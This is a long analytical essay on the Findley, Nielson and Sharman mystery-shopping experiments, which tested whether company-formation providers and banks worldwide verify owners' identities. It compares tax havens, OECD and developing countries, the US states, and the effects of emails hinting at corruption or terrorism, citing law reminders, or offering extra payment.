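The researchers lied to several thousand businesses about who they were and what they wanted. Their conditions for using deception derive from the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the late 1970s.

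The burden on each provider was small. The estimated time per reply was originally three to five minutes, and the 2017 article raises it to between five and ten. For 2,781 replies, the two estimates give a range of roughly 140 to 460 hours, not counting the time providers spent reading emails they didn't answer. Enquiries that lead nowhere are a normal part of the business, and many of the replies were stock text. A few recipients were angry enough to threaten to call the police, but lasting harm seems unlikely.

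The claim that no other method would have worked is stronger, because asking for consent first would have ruined the test. A provider that knows researchers are watching will behave better than usual.

The benefits are harder to judge in advance because they depend on whether governments act on the results. Before the experiment, nobody had measured globally whether providers follow the identification rule, and crimes involving anonymous companies do serious damage. That seems enough to justify taking a few minutes of a provider's time, though it would not justify exposing a firm to prosecution for its answer to a fictional client.

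The researchers destroyed the identifying details, so a regulator could learn from the results how often firms in a country had offered a company without identification, but not which firms had done so.

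## Did providers in the United States and other rich countries comply less than those in tax havens?

Providers in rich countries were about three times as likely as those in tax havens to offer a company without asking for identification. In their 2012 report, Findley and colleagues measured this with the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of approaches needed to get such an offer. The count was 25.2 for tax havens, 12 for developing countries and 7.8 for developed ones.

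Sharman's first test had found the same pattern, but nearly all of its lax rich-country providers were British or American. Only 63 of the 507 providers in the new test's developed group were American, too few to produce the gap by themselves. Findley and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a count of around 10 for OECD countries instead of 7.8, probably because it added the US sample, where so many approaches went unanswered that few produced any result.

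### How the gap depends on the measure

The article by Allred and colleagues, which leaves out the US sample, gives a fuller breakdown for the emails. In the table, the share of replies that asked for no photo identification is calculated from their percentages.

| | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all approaches** | | | |
| No reply | 33.5% | 46.6% | 55.5% |
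| Asked for certified photo identification | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| Asked for no photo identification | 4.8% | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| Offered a company below the full standard | 23.6% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| **Share of replies** | | | |
| Asked for no photo identification | 7% | 25% | 18% |
| Offered a company below the full standard | 35.5% | 51.2% | 55.6% |

(The article also gives the OECD rate of full compliance as 13.8% in one place, but its detailed results work out at 13.3%.)

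Haven providers asked for certified documents almost three times as often as OECD providers, and they were far less likely to ask for nothing. But if partial compliance counts as a failure, the two groups' failure rates are close, at 23.6% of approaches to haven providers and 27.4% of approaches to OECD providers. Chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in seven. Haven providers lose most of their lead on this measure because they accepted uncertified scans more often, in 19% of approaches compared with 14%. They also replied to more emails, which gave them more opportunities to fail in this way.

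Forming a shell company without giving a name was much harder in tax havens than in rich countries. But a buyer with a convincing forged ID scan would have needed to approach about four providers in any of the three country groups.

Among providers that replied, those in tax havens again complied clearly more often than the rest. Those in developing countries complied least, with 55.6% of replies below the full standard, but the four-point difference from OECD countries is small enough to be due to chance. Providers in developing countries usually asked for some kind of identification but seldom for a certified copy, so they did better than OECD providers at asking for any identification, but not at meeting the full standard.

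### Countries that break the pattern

Compliance in rich countries and tax havens overlapped a good deal, despite the difference in averages. Findley and colleagues ranked every country that received at least 25 emails, and eight had no non-compliant replies: the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Denmark, Israel, Jersey, Jordan, the Seychelles and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, Denmark and Israel belong to the OECD. Canada, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Australia and Britain ranked near the bottom, but so did Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines. Barbados, an offshore centre, ranked below the United States as a whole.

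Some countries may have had no failures by luck. A country with a true failure rate equal to the international average of 8.4% would have about an 11% chance of no failures in 25 approaches. Luck is a less likely explanation for the Seychelles, which had no failures in 55 replies.

The Cayman Islands and Denmark both get the best possible Dodgy Shopping Count, but their providers differed in the documents they required. Cayman providers very often asked for certified documents, while Danish providers very often accepted weaker ones, so a forged scan would have worked much more often in Denmark.

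### The United States

The firms in the US sample left 78% of emails unanswered. In 274 of their 660 replies (41.5%), they offered a company without asking for identification. Excluding refusals, that share rises to 82%, compared with 20% in the international sample. The earlier World Bank study, which also excluded refusals, found a similar US share of 89%, but from only 27 replies.

As a share of all approaches, non-compliance was 9.2% in the United States and 8.4% in the international sample, a difference that could be due to chance. The US rate was lower than the rate of about 13% for developed countries. Findley and colleagues write that an anonymous company is easier to get in the United States than in the rest of the world. The evidence for a large difference comes from the firms that replied.

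In the 2012 report, only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample met the full standard, or 0.58% (the report misprints the proportion as 0.00058 instead of 0.0058). Most of those firms never replied, so the share of the 660 replies is a better measure. That share was 1.5%, compared with about 55% in tax havens.

Most of the unanswered emails in the US sample went to law firms. Law firms replied to only 16.6% of approaches, while incorporation services, which specialise in forming companies, replied to 55.5%. These rates imply that about six out of seven emails in the US sample went to law firms, so the national average mostly reflects law firms, which a shopper would soon learn to skip. Incorporation services were also especially unlikely to ask for identification, and if they were a country, they would rank second from last, ahead of only Kenya.

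### Why a state can look strict

Findley and colleagues also ranked the American states and found Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada among the worst. This particularly worried them because providers in those three states are the most likely to sell companies to foreigners. They found no non-compliant providers in eleven other states.

Providers in those eleven states were not necessarily careful. The Dodgy Shopping Count treats an unanswered email as a failed attempt to get an anonymous company, so silence improves a state's score as much as a request for a passport. Suppose researchers send 100 emails to firms in each of two states. In the first, ten firms reply and four of them ask for no identification, which gives a count of 25. In the second, 50 firms reply and ten ask for no identification, which gives a count of 10. The first state looks much stricter, even though 40% of its replies broke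 the rule, compared with 20% in the second.

Utah scores well in the state ranking, but many of its firms refused or did not answer, and hardly any American firm asked for certified documents. The ranking also includes every state, however few emails the researchers sent there. The 660 replies average only about 13 per state, so the order of most states means little. The result for Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada is more believable because it fits what federal auditors and earlier undercover buyers had found.

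### Why the havens were stricter

The researchers' main explanation is outside pressure. Many havens depend on selling companies and have little power to resist larger countries, so being blacklisted by FATF could seriously harm them. Sharman (2019), in *Solving the Beneficial Ownership Conundrum*, argues that the threat of blacklisting from June 2000 onwards probably pushed many of them to license their providers and enforce the rules. Most OECD members never faced comparable pressure. Jersey Finance, which promotes the island's finance industry, commissioned Sharman's paper and hoped to use it to publicize Jersey's record. The underlying experiments had other funders, including the Australian and Norwegian research councils.

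The pattern fits this account, but nobody ran a test of this kind before 2000, so there is no way to check whether haven providers became stricter after the blacklist or had been fairly strict all along.

Britain offers a partial test, because it had the law without the pressure to comply. A European directive of 2005 required providers to identify their customers. According to Sharman, British law exempted businesses that carried out one-off transactions, and several large providers claimed that selling a company counted as one. He finds this argument strained, since many providers go on supplying directors and other services for years, and he thinks the lack of enforcement mattered more. Enforcement fell to the tax authority, which was short of money and had little reason to treat inspecting providers as its main job. British providers did much worse than those in most offshore centres,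 including Britain's own dependencies, which suggests that a legal duty achieves little without enforcement.

Allred and colleagues conclude that OECD countries need to enforce their existing laws better, not pass new ones. That is reasonable advice for Britain, but American governments had no law requiring providers to identify their customers. Sharman more accurately names the United States as by far the biggest problem, because it neither licensed providers nor kept a registry of owners.

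Cost is a less likely explanation. Findley and colleagues argue that if poor countries did better than rich ones, the rule can't be very expensive to enforce, so rich governments must be unwilling to enforce it. This is convincing for the United States and Britain, which can afford inspectors. The results from poor countries are weaker evidence that full compliance is cheap, because their providers asked for certified documents least often. Allred and colleagues suggest that these countries may lack the resources or incentives to enforce the standard. A provider can ask for a passport scan at almost no cost, but a regulator needs staff to make thousands of providers insist on a certified copy.

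Providers' usual customers may matter too. A provider in the Cayman Islands deals with foreigners all the time and probably has a standard list of documents to request from them, whereas a business lawyer in Ohio may never have formed a company for anyone abroad. Allred and colleagues report that in a survey after the experiment, roughly 70% of providers were unaware of the international standards, and awareness was higher in tax havens. But the higher awareness may be another result of regulation, since a provider that has to pass an inspection will learn the rules. The data can't separate the effects of experience, licensing and fear of the blacklist, because all three tended to be present in the havens.

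### Does a strict identity check make a haven less secretive?

The strongest objections concern what the experiment left out, since a provider can collect a perfect copy of a passport and then keep it from everyone who asks. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, responded to Sharman's early findings in *Study* (2012). It accepted that the Cayman Islands had done well but called customer checks only one part of secrecy. It pointed to a Cayman confidentiality law under which a person could go to prison for up to four years merely for asking for confidential information, with exceptions that the network considered very limited. A journalist, or an official from a poor country with few lawyers, might therefore learn no more from a Cayman provider that checked its customers' identities than from an American one that did not.

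The Bangkok arms case gives this objection some support. The experiment found no noncompliance among providers in the United Arab Emirates, yet the country's government was one of the two that had not answered the United Nations panel's questions.

Morriss and Ku (2025) reply that the havens can no longer keep such secrets easily. They trace the growth of treaties on legal assistance and tax information exchange, along with the Common Reporting Standard, under which countries automatically send each other details of financial accounts held by foreigners. They argue that these agreements have greatly reduced the scope for secrecy everywhere. However, they rely on treaties, statutes and historical literature, which are better evidence of what governments have agreed to do than of how quickly a haven answers a difficult request.

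The experiment measured only whether the owner's name would be on file, and providers in tax havens did better on this than those in rich countries. Even a sealed record is better than none, because a court order, a treaty or a leak may open it.

### Whether important clients get the same treatment

The Tax Justice Network also suggested that havens apply strict rules to "little people" but waive them for wealthy clients they already know and trust. If so, an unknown consultant writing from a free email account would face the strict rules, and the experiment would overstate how well havens police the clients who matter most. The network attributed this claim to unnamed insiders and gave no figures. The undercover meeting in the Seychelles is one example of this practice.

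Leaked files are a better check because providers did not write them for outsiders. Sharman looked at the records of two offshore providers and reports some lapses in identifying owners, but many more cases in which clients had to prove who they were. He gives no counts and does not separate rich clients from ordinary ones, so his findings do not settle whether the network's suspicion is correct.

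After the 2016 Panama Papers leak from a Panamanian law firm, Sharman wrote in Good Authority that offshore firms were far from blameless. He added that the leak covered some 200,000 offshore companies, while the United States had more than 15 million companies. The comparison is lopsided because the 15 million include ordinary businesses with staff and customers, while the 200,000 came from a single firm's files. Allred and colleagues put the number of companies in the British Virgin Islands alone at more than 800,000.

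### Where the company is, and who sold it

Like Sharman's first test, the global experiment ranked places by the providers based there, not by the companies registered there. The two can differ. For example, over half of the companies in the Panama Papers were registered in the British Virgin Islands, but the law firm behind them was Panamanian. Allred and colleagues reproduce the experiment's plain email, which asks for "an international corporation" without naming a country. A lax provider in London could therefore have been offering to set up a company in the Caribbean.

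Longer chains of intermediaries make this worse. A wholesaler in a haven may deal only with a retailer in another country and never meet the owner. One of Sharman's conditions for effective regulation is that every intermediary in the chain can find out who the owner is. An email to a single provider can't test that, because it reaches only the intermediary nearest the customer.

The mix of firms in each group could also account for part of the gap. None of the comparisons above holds the type of firm constant, and in the United States compliance varied greatly by type of firm. If havens have more specialist providers and specialists are laxer everywhere, comparing similar firms would widen the havens' lead. It would narrow that lead if specialists outside the United States are instead more careful than law firms.

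Britain's result in Sharman's first test may also reflect how the providers were chosen. Tax Research UK's *New study*, written by a campaigner against tax abuse, says that Sharman had asked for help in finding "some likely targets". If any of the seven British providers were suggested by someone who already thought them lax, it is less surprising that all seven failed. In the global experiment, where most names came from web searches, Britain still did badly.

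Lax compliance also does not prove that criminals use a provider. *A Tale of Two Studies* (2014), by a frequent collaborator of Sharman's, critiques an article that used the same experiment to discuss terrorism. It praises the study's quality as excellent but objects to the conclusions about which jurisdictions help terrorists, because nobody has established that terrorists regularly use shell companies. The objection is weaker for corruption, since investigators have repeatedly found shell companies in corruption cases. Even there, the experiment measured how readily providers offered anonymous companies, not how many criminals bought them.

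### What the secrecy rankings add

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a tax haven. The Tax Justice Network, in *New report* (2012), welcomed the full results and said it had long regarded big countries as central to the problem. It objected that the researchers used "tax haven" to mean a small jurisdiction, whereas it sees Britain as the centre of a "spider's web" of satellite havens. It also noted that the experiment tested a single issue, while the network's own Financial Secrecy Index used 15 indicators.

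The United States ranks first in the 2025 edition of that index, followed by Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and Luxembourg. The index combines a secrecy score, based on each country's laws and regulations, with the amount of financial business the country does for foreigners, so the ranking does not confirm the mystery-shopping results. According to the Tax Justice Network's *Indexes & tools* page, a higher rank does not necessarily mean that a country is more secretive.

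Scores on the Financial Secrecy Index fit the conventional view that tax havens are more secretive than the United States. Bou Mansour, in *Financial secrecy rocks democracies, Financial Secrecy Index finds*, reports that the United States has a secrecy score of 68.6 out of 100 and accounts for a quarter of the world's offshore financial services. BVI News' *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (2025) reports scores of 72 for the British Virgin Islands and 73 for the Cayman Islands. The United States ranks above them on the index because it provides far more offshore financial services.

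The United States' lead in the index also owes a lot to matters other than company formation. A key reason it first topped the index in 2022 was its refusal to share information about foreigners' accounts with their home tax authorities, according to *US lands top spot as world's biggest enabler of financial secrecy*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). But in ICIJ's *US lags on financial transparency compared to other developed nations, researchers say* (2024), Daniel Haberly, a co-author of the 2022 paper on the experiments, describes the country as a hub for shell companies and cites Delaware and Florida as states that made it easy to form one without disclosing the owner.

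British providers asked for identification less often than Cayman ones in 2011 and 2012, but Britain's secrecy score in 2025 was much lower, at 45 to Cayman's 73. Changes in the law since 2012 may explain some of the difference. The index also covers many kinds of secrecy, so a country can do well on most of them even if its formation firms often don't ask for identification.

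## Did suspicious customers, reminders of the law or extra money change the answer?

Providers were much less likely to offer a company without identification when the email hinted at terrorism, mostly because more of them ignored it. Naming the American tax authority probably reduced such offers too. Hinting at corruption, mentioning the international rule and offering extra money made no clear difference. These comparisons are more reliable than those between countries because the emails were assigned at random.

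| Email | What it changed or added | Idea it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The customer lives in a country with a reputation for corruption and advises on government procurement | Providers check risky customers more closely |
| Terrorism | The customer is Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni and works in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities | Providers check risky customers more closely |
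| FATF | FATF requires identification | Providers break the rule because they don't know it |
| Penalties | FATF sets a standard, and breaking it may bring legal penalties | Providers obey when they fear punishment |
| IRS (US sample only) | The IRS enforces disclosure rules | Providers obey when they fear punishment |
| Norms | Most countries have accepted the standard, and reputable businessmen want to do right | Providers obey when they think it proper |
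| American origin | The customer comes from the United States | The customer's nationality matters |
| Premium | The customer will pay extra for confidentiality | Money outweighs the rule |

The corruption and terrorism emails tested FATF's risk-based approach, which requires providers to check riskier customers more closely. The researchers took the details from FATF's warning signs, which include corruption-prone countries, unsupervised charities and clients who offer to pay extra.

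The reminders of the law came from a scholarly dispute about why people obey international rules, which Baradaran, Findley and colleagues examine in *Does International Law Matter?* "Rationalists" stress the fear of penalties, while "constructivists" stress shared norms and the wish to behave properly. The "managerial" school blames most violations on ignorance or vague rules. Each theory predicts that the email based on it will make providers more careful.

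The next table gives the main results from the 2012 report by Findley and colleagues, as shares of all approaches.

| Email | Approaches | No identification | Weaker identification | Certified identification | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International sample** | | | | | | |
| Plain | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
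| Terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| FATF | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Premium | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| **US sample** | | | | | | |
| Plain | 829 | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| Corruption | 533 | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 78.2% |
| Terrorism | 557 | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
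| FATF | 549 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 11.3% | 76.0% |
| IRS | 553 | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 79.9% |

### Customers who looked corrupt

The corrupt-looking customers came from eight countries, which the researchers nicknamed "Guineastan". Four have "Guinea" in their names and four are former Soviet republics in Central Asia. One of the customers, "Abdullo Ogorodov" of Uzbekistan, advised on public procurement and wanted the company kept confidential "in case of any complications down the road".

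Providers offered these customers a company without identification about as often as they offered one to a Scandinavian. The rate was 8.9% for these customers and 8.7% for the Scandinavian in the international sample, and 10.1% and 11.1% in the US sample. A few hundred emails are too few to reliably detect a true rise or fall of about three percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

In the international sample, the share of providers that never replied was almost nine percentage points higher for the corruption email than for the plain one. About one in six providers that would have answered the plain email therefore ignored the corruption email. This is the clearest sign that providers noticed the risk at all.

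In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, a short summary of their work, Findley, Nielson and Sharman call it alarming that the corruption email also lowered compliance. Their 2012 report adds that the providers that did reply were less likely to demand certified documents. The raw counts do not support this second claim under either way of calculating the results.

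| Outcome, international sample | Plain, all 1,118 approaches | Corruption, all 429 approaches | Plain, 616 replies | Corruption, 199 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 15.7% | 19.1% |
| Weaker identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 29.9% | 30.2% |
| Certified identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | – | – |

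Providers that replied to a corrupt-looking customer asked for roughly the same documents as those that replied to an ordinary one. Demands for certified identification fell by 3.7 percentage points as a share of all approaches, but about four-fifths of that fall occurred because fewer providers replied. As a share of replies, demands fell by only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

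Even this comparison of replies needs care, because it is no longer randomised. Random assignment made the 1,118 providers that got the plain email similar to the 429 that got the corruption email. But the wording influenced whether providers replied, so the 616 and the 199 that did may be different kinds of firms.

Suppose 60 of every 100 providers would answer the plain email, 20 of them strict and 40 lax. If half of the strict providers don't answer the corruption email and all the others respond as before, 50 replies remain, and the strict share of replies falls from 33% to 20%. The industry would look more careless with corrupt customers, even though no provider had lowered its standards.

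Comparing all approaches avoids this problem but has another. If a strict provider ignores a suspicious customer but would have asked an ordinary one for a certified passport copy, the compliance rate falls even though the suspicious customer gets nothing. The corruption result is therefore less alarming than the researchers suggest. It still counts against the risk-based approach, because providers were as likely to offer an anonymous company to a corrupt-looking customer as to anyone else.

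### Customers who hinted at terrorism

One of the customers in the terrorism email was "Ahmed Haddad", a Lebanese citizen in Saudi Arabia who advised Muslim aid organisations and wanted to disclose as little as possible. Compared with ordinary customers, offers without identification fell from 8.7% to 5.4% of approaches in the international sample and from 11.1% to 5.7% in the US sample. A customer like Haddad would have to approach an average of 18.5 providers in the international sample to get such an offer, compared with 11.5 for an ordinary customer. In the US sample, the averages were 17.4 and 9.

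Offers without identification fell mainly because fewer providers replied to the suspicious customer. In the international sample, the share that did not reply rose by 13 points, so roughly a quarter of the providers that would have answered an ordinary customer ignored this one. If the rest had treated him like any other customer, offers without identification would still have fallen to 6.6%. By this rough calculation, the missing replies account for about two-thirds of the drop in the international sample and three-quarters in the US sample.

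Most failures to reply in the experiment probably had nothing to do with risk. But because assignment was random, there are few explanations for the extra 13 points other than who the customer was.

Baradaran, Findley and colleagues (2014), in *Funding Terror*, call the terrorism results mixed. They welcome the fall in offers without identification but count it as a bad sign that fewer providers asked for weaker identification. That second judgement seems too harsh, because a provider that sends no reply instead of accepting an unverified scan has made the customer's task harder. The terrorism email got an offer below the full standard, whether with weaker identification or none, in 16.5% of international approaches, compared with 25.1% for the plain email. So a customer with a forged scan would also have found it harder to get a company.

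Providers avoided the terrorism-risk customer, but those that replied did not check him much more closely. In the international sample, 36.5% of those that replied to him asked for certified identification, compared with 34.3% of those that replied to the plain email. One provider told a customer with this profile that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25" and needed no documents.

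It is also unclear what the providers were avoiding, because the email changed the customer's name, nationality, country of residence and clients all at once. A provider might have suspected terrorism, disliked dealing with Arabs or Muslims, or expected trouble with international payments. FATF's warning signs also apply to many honest aid workers, so the experiment can't separate good risk assessment from prejudice.

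There is also disagreement about how much the result matters for terrorism. In *Funding Terror*, Baradaran and colleagues argue that shell companies give terrorists a way to move money unseen, while *A Tale of Two Studies* questions whether terrorists regularly use them. One figure in *Funding Terror* lends some support to that doubt. It puts the cost of the 2005 London transit bombings at about $15,000, an amount that hardly requires an offshore structure. The article's case is stronger for a large organisation such as al-Qaeda, which it estimates needed $30–50 million a year.

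### Reminders of the international rule

The FATF email had almost no effect on offers without identification, which went from 8.7% to 9.0% in the international sample and from 11.1% to 9.8% in the US sample. With an added warning about penalties, the international rate was 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The journal articles that followed report somewhat different effects. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, analysed emails to 1,264 firms and found that the penalties email made providers significantly less likely to reply and less likely to comply. They also found some evidence that the norms email increased non-compliance, the opposite of what constructivists would predict. The FATF email and the American customer had no significant effect on compliance.

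Most of these effects faded when Allred and colleagues analysed a larger set of firms from the same experiment. Non-compliance was 8.4% of approaches for the plain email, 8.1% for the FATF email, 7.4% for the penalties email and 9.8% for the norms email, and none of the three differed significantly from the plain email. Firms demanded certified identification slightly less often under all three reminders, but those differences weren't significant either. The only significant change was in refusals, which fell from 10.7% with the plain email to 7.7% with the penalties email, although the theory had predicted a rise.

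The reminder emails did not test the effect of information alone, however, because the customer also made clear that he hoped to get round the rule. In all three, he cited the rule and then added that he would rather not give detailed personal information. In the plain email, he asked for confidentiality only in general terms. The information might have made some providers stricter while the request encouraged others to be lenient, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

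### The tax authority's name

The IRS email worked better. Offers without identification in the US sample fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 30. Findley and colleagues found in their 2015 article that only the terrorism and IRS emails reduced such offers.

This was a bluff, since the IRS does not enforce identification rules for company formation. According to Baradaran and colleagues, the agency's website only listed the IRS as a partner of FATF. American providers may still have reacted because they knew the IRS and had reason to fear it, whereas few would have dealt with FATF.

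The IRS email did not lead providers to ask for passports. Providers demanded certified identification in response to only two of the 553 emails, and the share of emails that got no reply rose from 72.6% to 79.9%. Some providers may have feared the law, but others may have suspected that a stranger who mentioned the IRS unprompted was a tax cheat or an undercover agent.

*Funding Terror* reports that mentioning American rules in this email increased compliance, while the 2015 article reports that it lowered compliance. The first claim probably means that fewer providers made a non-compliant offer, and the second that fewer took an active step to comply. Hardly any American provider asked for certified documents, so the only common step of that kind was refusing the customer, and refusals fell from 12.8% to 9.8%.

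### Why tax-haven firms reacted differently

Allred and colleagues expected providers in tax havens to react more strongly to the reminders, because a blacklisting could do their countries so much harm. They registered the plan to compare country groups before the experiment began, so they did not choose the comparison after seeing the results.

Haven providers did react, but not in one direction:

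- The FATF email brought more replies. Silence fell from 35% to 26%, and requests for weaker identification rose from 16% to 25%, while demands for certified documents stayed at about 40%.
- The penalties email cut demands for certified documents from 40% to 24% and raised silence from 35% to 45%.
- The norms email raised refusals from 6% to 14% and cut silence to 23%.

None of the reminders significantly changed the responses in OECD countries. In developing countries, the FATF email raised the non-response rate from 51% to 65%. The norms email raised it to 61% and lowered the refusal rate from 13% to 6%.

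Allred and colleagues think the penalties email led otherwise compliant haven providers to ignore the customer. That probably explains part of the result, but the share of providers that did not reply rose by only 10.5 percentage points, while the share demanding certified documents fell by 16.2. A rise in requests for weaker identification, which was not quite statistically significant, accounts for most of the remaining gap. The paper's explanation of the norms result is more convincing. The customer appealed to both sides' wish to do the right thing and then asked to avoid disclosure, so a provider that knew the rules might well have found him insincere.

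Allred and colleagues compared three reminders with the plain email on five outcomes, for the whole sample and for each of the three country groups, making 60 comparisons. If the reminders had no effect, about one comparison in 20, or three of the 60, would still look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The researchers found eight significant differences.

The researchers applied two corrections for running many tests. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results accepted as real. In tax havens, the fall in certified demands under the penalties email and the rise in refusals under the norms email remained significant after both corrections. In developing countries, the rise in non-response to the FATF email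 also remained significant after both, but the two norms results did so only after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The same caution applies to the main results in the 2012 report, which compares nine treatment groups with the plain email on five outcomes. By a rough calculation, the rise in non-replies after the terrorism email would remain significant in both samples after a Bonferroni correction for those 45 comparisons, as would the fall in American offers to form a company without identification. The fall in such offers after the IRS email would no longer be significant, and neither would the effect of the premium. Those two results deserve less confidence, though the correction is strict enough to reject some real effects.

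### Did providers know the rule?

The FATF email had only a weak effect, so Findley and colleagues concluded that ignorance does not cause non-compliance. But in the survey mentioned earlier, roughly 70% of providers did not know the global standard.

The two findings are compatible. The FATF email contained something new for most providers but did not make them ask for more documents. One sentence from a stranger citing his own internet searches is a poor way to teach anyone the law. A provider in a country that has not written the standard into law could also check with a lawyer and correctly conclude that it had no duty to ask. The experiment shows that a passing mention of the rule is not enough, but licensing, training or a letter from a regulator might still work.

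The 70% figure may be too high, since providers that ignore a rule have a motive to claim they had never heard of it. But even a much lower figure would mean that many firms did not know about the standard their governments had promised to enforce.

### Can providers be bribed?

The 2012 report states that a significant proportion of providers "can be bribed to flout international rules". Its evidence is the email offering to pay a premium, which the researchers sent only to the international sample. Demands for certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2% of approaches, a drop that would occur by chance about one time in 26.

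The promise of extra money did not seem to work as a bribe. Of the providers approached by the customer who made it, 6.0% offered a company without identification, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary customer, although that difference could be due to chance. When offers with weak identification are included, the customer who promised extra money got an offer below the full standard in 23.6% of approaches, and the ordinary customer in 25.1%.

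A five-point rise in non-replies matches most of the fall in demands for certified documents, while refusals and requests for weaker identification each rose by about one point. These numbers fit better with some strict providers taking the offer of extra money as a warning and dropping the customer, in line with FATF's guidance, than with providers relaxing their demands for a higher fee, though some may have done so.

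The wording also makes it doubtful that the offer was a "bribe". The customer offered to pay a premium to keep his business confidential, which a provider could take as a request for a nominee director, a service that is lawful in many countries. The email named no sum, and a provider might accept an offer in person that they would refuse from a stranger in writing.

One American provider replied to a terrorism email by saying that the business could well be a front for funding terrorism and insulting the customer for using a free email account. It added that it would not consider the work for less than $5,000 a month. The researchers did not send the email offering extra money to the US sample, so they did not test how many other American firms would do the work for a higher fee.

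## Could such a company get a bank account?

An anonymous company could sometimes get a bank account, but the account was harder to get than the company. Of the 17 providers that offered Sharman an anonymous company in his first test, only five also offered an account without certified identification. When he, Findley and Nielson later wrote to about 5,000 banks on behalf of real companies, roughly one in 30 was willing to proceed without identifying the owner. Banks were only slightly more cautious with risky companies than with safe ones, and the amount of money on offer made no detectable difference.

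### What a company can do without an account

Large sums of cash are bulky, conspicuous and slow to move across borders, so most serious financial crime has to pass through a bank. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) describes a shell company with a bank account as perhaps the most common tool for money laundering, cross-border corruption and tax evasion. Without an account, a company can't receive a bribe disguised as a consulting fee or wire it to somebody else. The bank also gives the authorities a second chance to learn who the owner is, because international rules require it to identify the person behind a corporate customer even if the provider that set up the company never did.

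A company with no account can still own a house, a yacht or shares, provided somebody else pays for them. Sharman gives the example of a 36-storey building in Manhattan, which the Iranian government owned through shell companies for 30 years without anyone noticing. A building that size collects rent, so at least one of those companies presumably had an account. Britain has since tried to stop foreign companies from owning land anonymously. *Guidance for registration of overseas entities on UK register of overseas entities* sets out when foreign companies that own UK land must register, and how someone must verify the information about their owners.

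An anonymous company can also hide an owner without having a bank account itself. Suppose police trace a payment to company A and find that its only shareholder is company B. If nobody knows who owns B, the police can't identify the person behind A. Company A does need an account, though, and its bank is supposed to ask who owns B.

### Accounts for Sharman's companies

Sharman went back to the 17 providers that had offered him an anonymous company and asked each for a bank account to go with it. Twelve said he would need notarized identity documents. The other five were two of the four American providers, two of the nine in other OECD countries, and one of the four offshore. Some of these five may still have asked for identification, because the group included any provider that would accept an uncertified scan.

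Sharman said an optimist could call the rules almost 90% effective, because only five of the 45 providers that replied offered both a company and an account on these terms. A pessimist would answer that a buyer can keep asking until a provider agrees. The sample is also small, so even if the 17 lax providers were a random draw from all such providers, the true share offering these accounts could be anywhere from about 10% to 56%.

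The two banks where Sharman opened accounts for his purchased companies had very different requirements. The provider in Singapore had picked the Cypriot bank because it accepted companies with bearer shares, and Sharman took it to be about the most permissive offshore bank available. It still asked for a passport copy, a utility bill, a bank reference and a long questionnaire about how he would use the account. It also kept the company's only share certificate, so that he could not transfer the company to someone else without the bank's knowledge. The American bank, one of the country's five largest, opened an account online for a company with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, and needed only a scan of his old driver's license.

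One bank in each country is too few to establish a national pattern, but Sharman found some support in a chart that a provider had published for its customers. The chart rated how thoroughly banks in various places checked new clients. Seychelles and Jersey were rated "very high" and Cyprus "medium". The United States was the only country rated "low".

Some of the easiest accounts to open were of little use. A bank that claimed to have a Somali licence and was managed from Liechtenstein gave Sharman's Nevada company an account based on the same scan. His transfers into the account always went through, but he was never able to take money out.

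Findley and colleagues recount that Britain's financial regulator reviewed the country's banks in 2011 and found that a third of them had not worked out who really owned their corporate customers, even when the risk of money laundering was very high. Some banks explained that the customers they had failed to check were "very nice". According to the Panama Papers, banks also ordered 15,600 shell companies directly from the Panamanian law firm at the centre of the leak.

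### Twelve companies and 5,000 banks

Sharman had reached the banks through providers. In *Banking bad?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025), Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached them directly. Their 2021 conference draft of the same study, *Behavioral Institutionalism*, gives the fullest account of the method.

The researchers set up a dozen companies in places with different reputations. Under FATF guidance a company takes on some of the risk of its home country, so a bank should treat a company from Bangladesh with more suspicion than one from New Zealand.

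| Where the company came from | What the bank was meant to notice |
|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand | Nothing (the placebo) |
| Britain | A large financial centre with recently tightened rules |
| Delaware, California | A government that pursues offenders abroad |
| British Virgin Islands, Seychelles | Tax evasion |
| Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh | Corruption |
| Pakistan (a trust and a company) | Terrorist financing |

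The Pakistani company did not quite exist. After two years the researchers were still trying to form it, and they told the banks so.

The researchers took their list of banks from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. They wrote to every head office for which they could find an email address, and to a random sample of branches. They sent each one three emails, three months apart, for a total of 15,563 emails. This sample is much better than one from a web search because it covers nearly all the banks that can send money abroad. The researchers did use web searches to find about 7,000 providers, and sent each of them one email asking for help opening an account.

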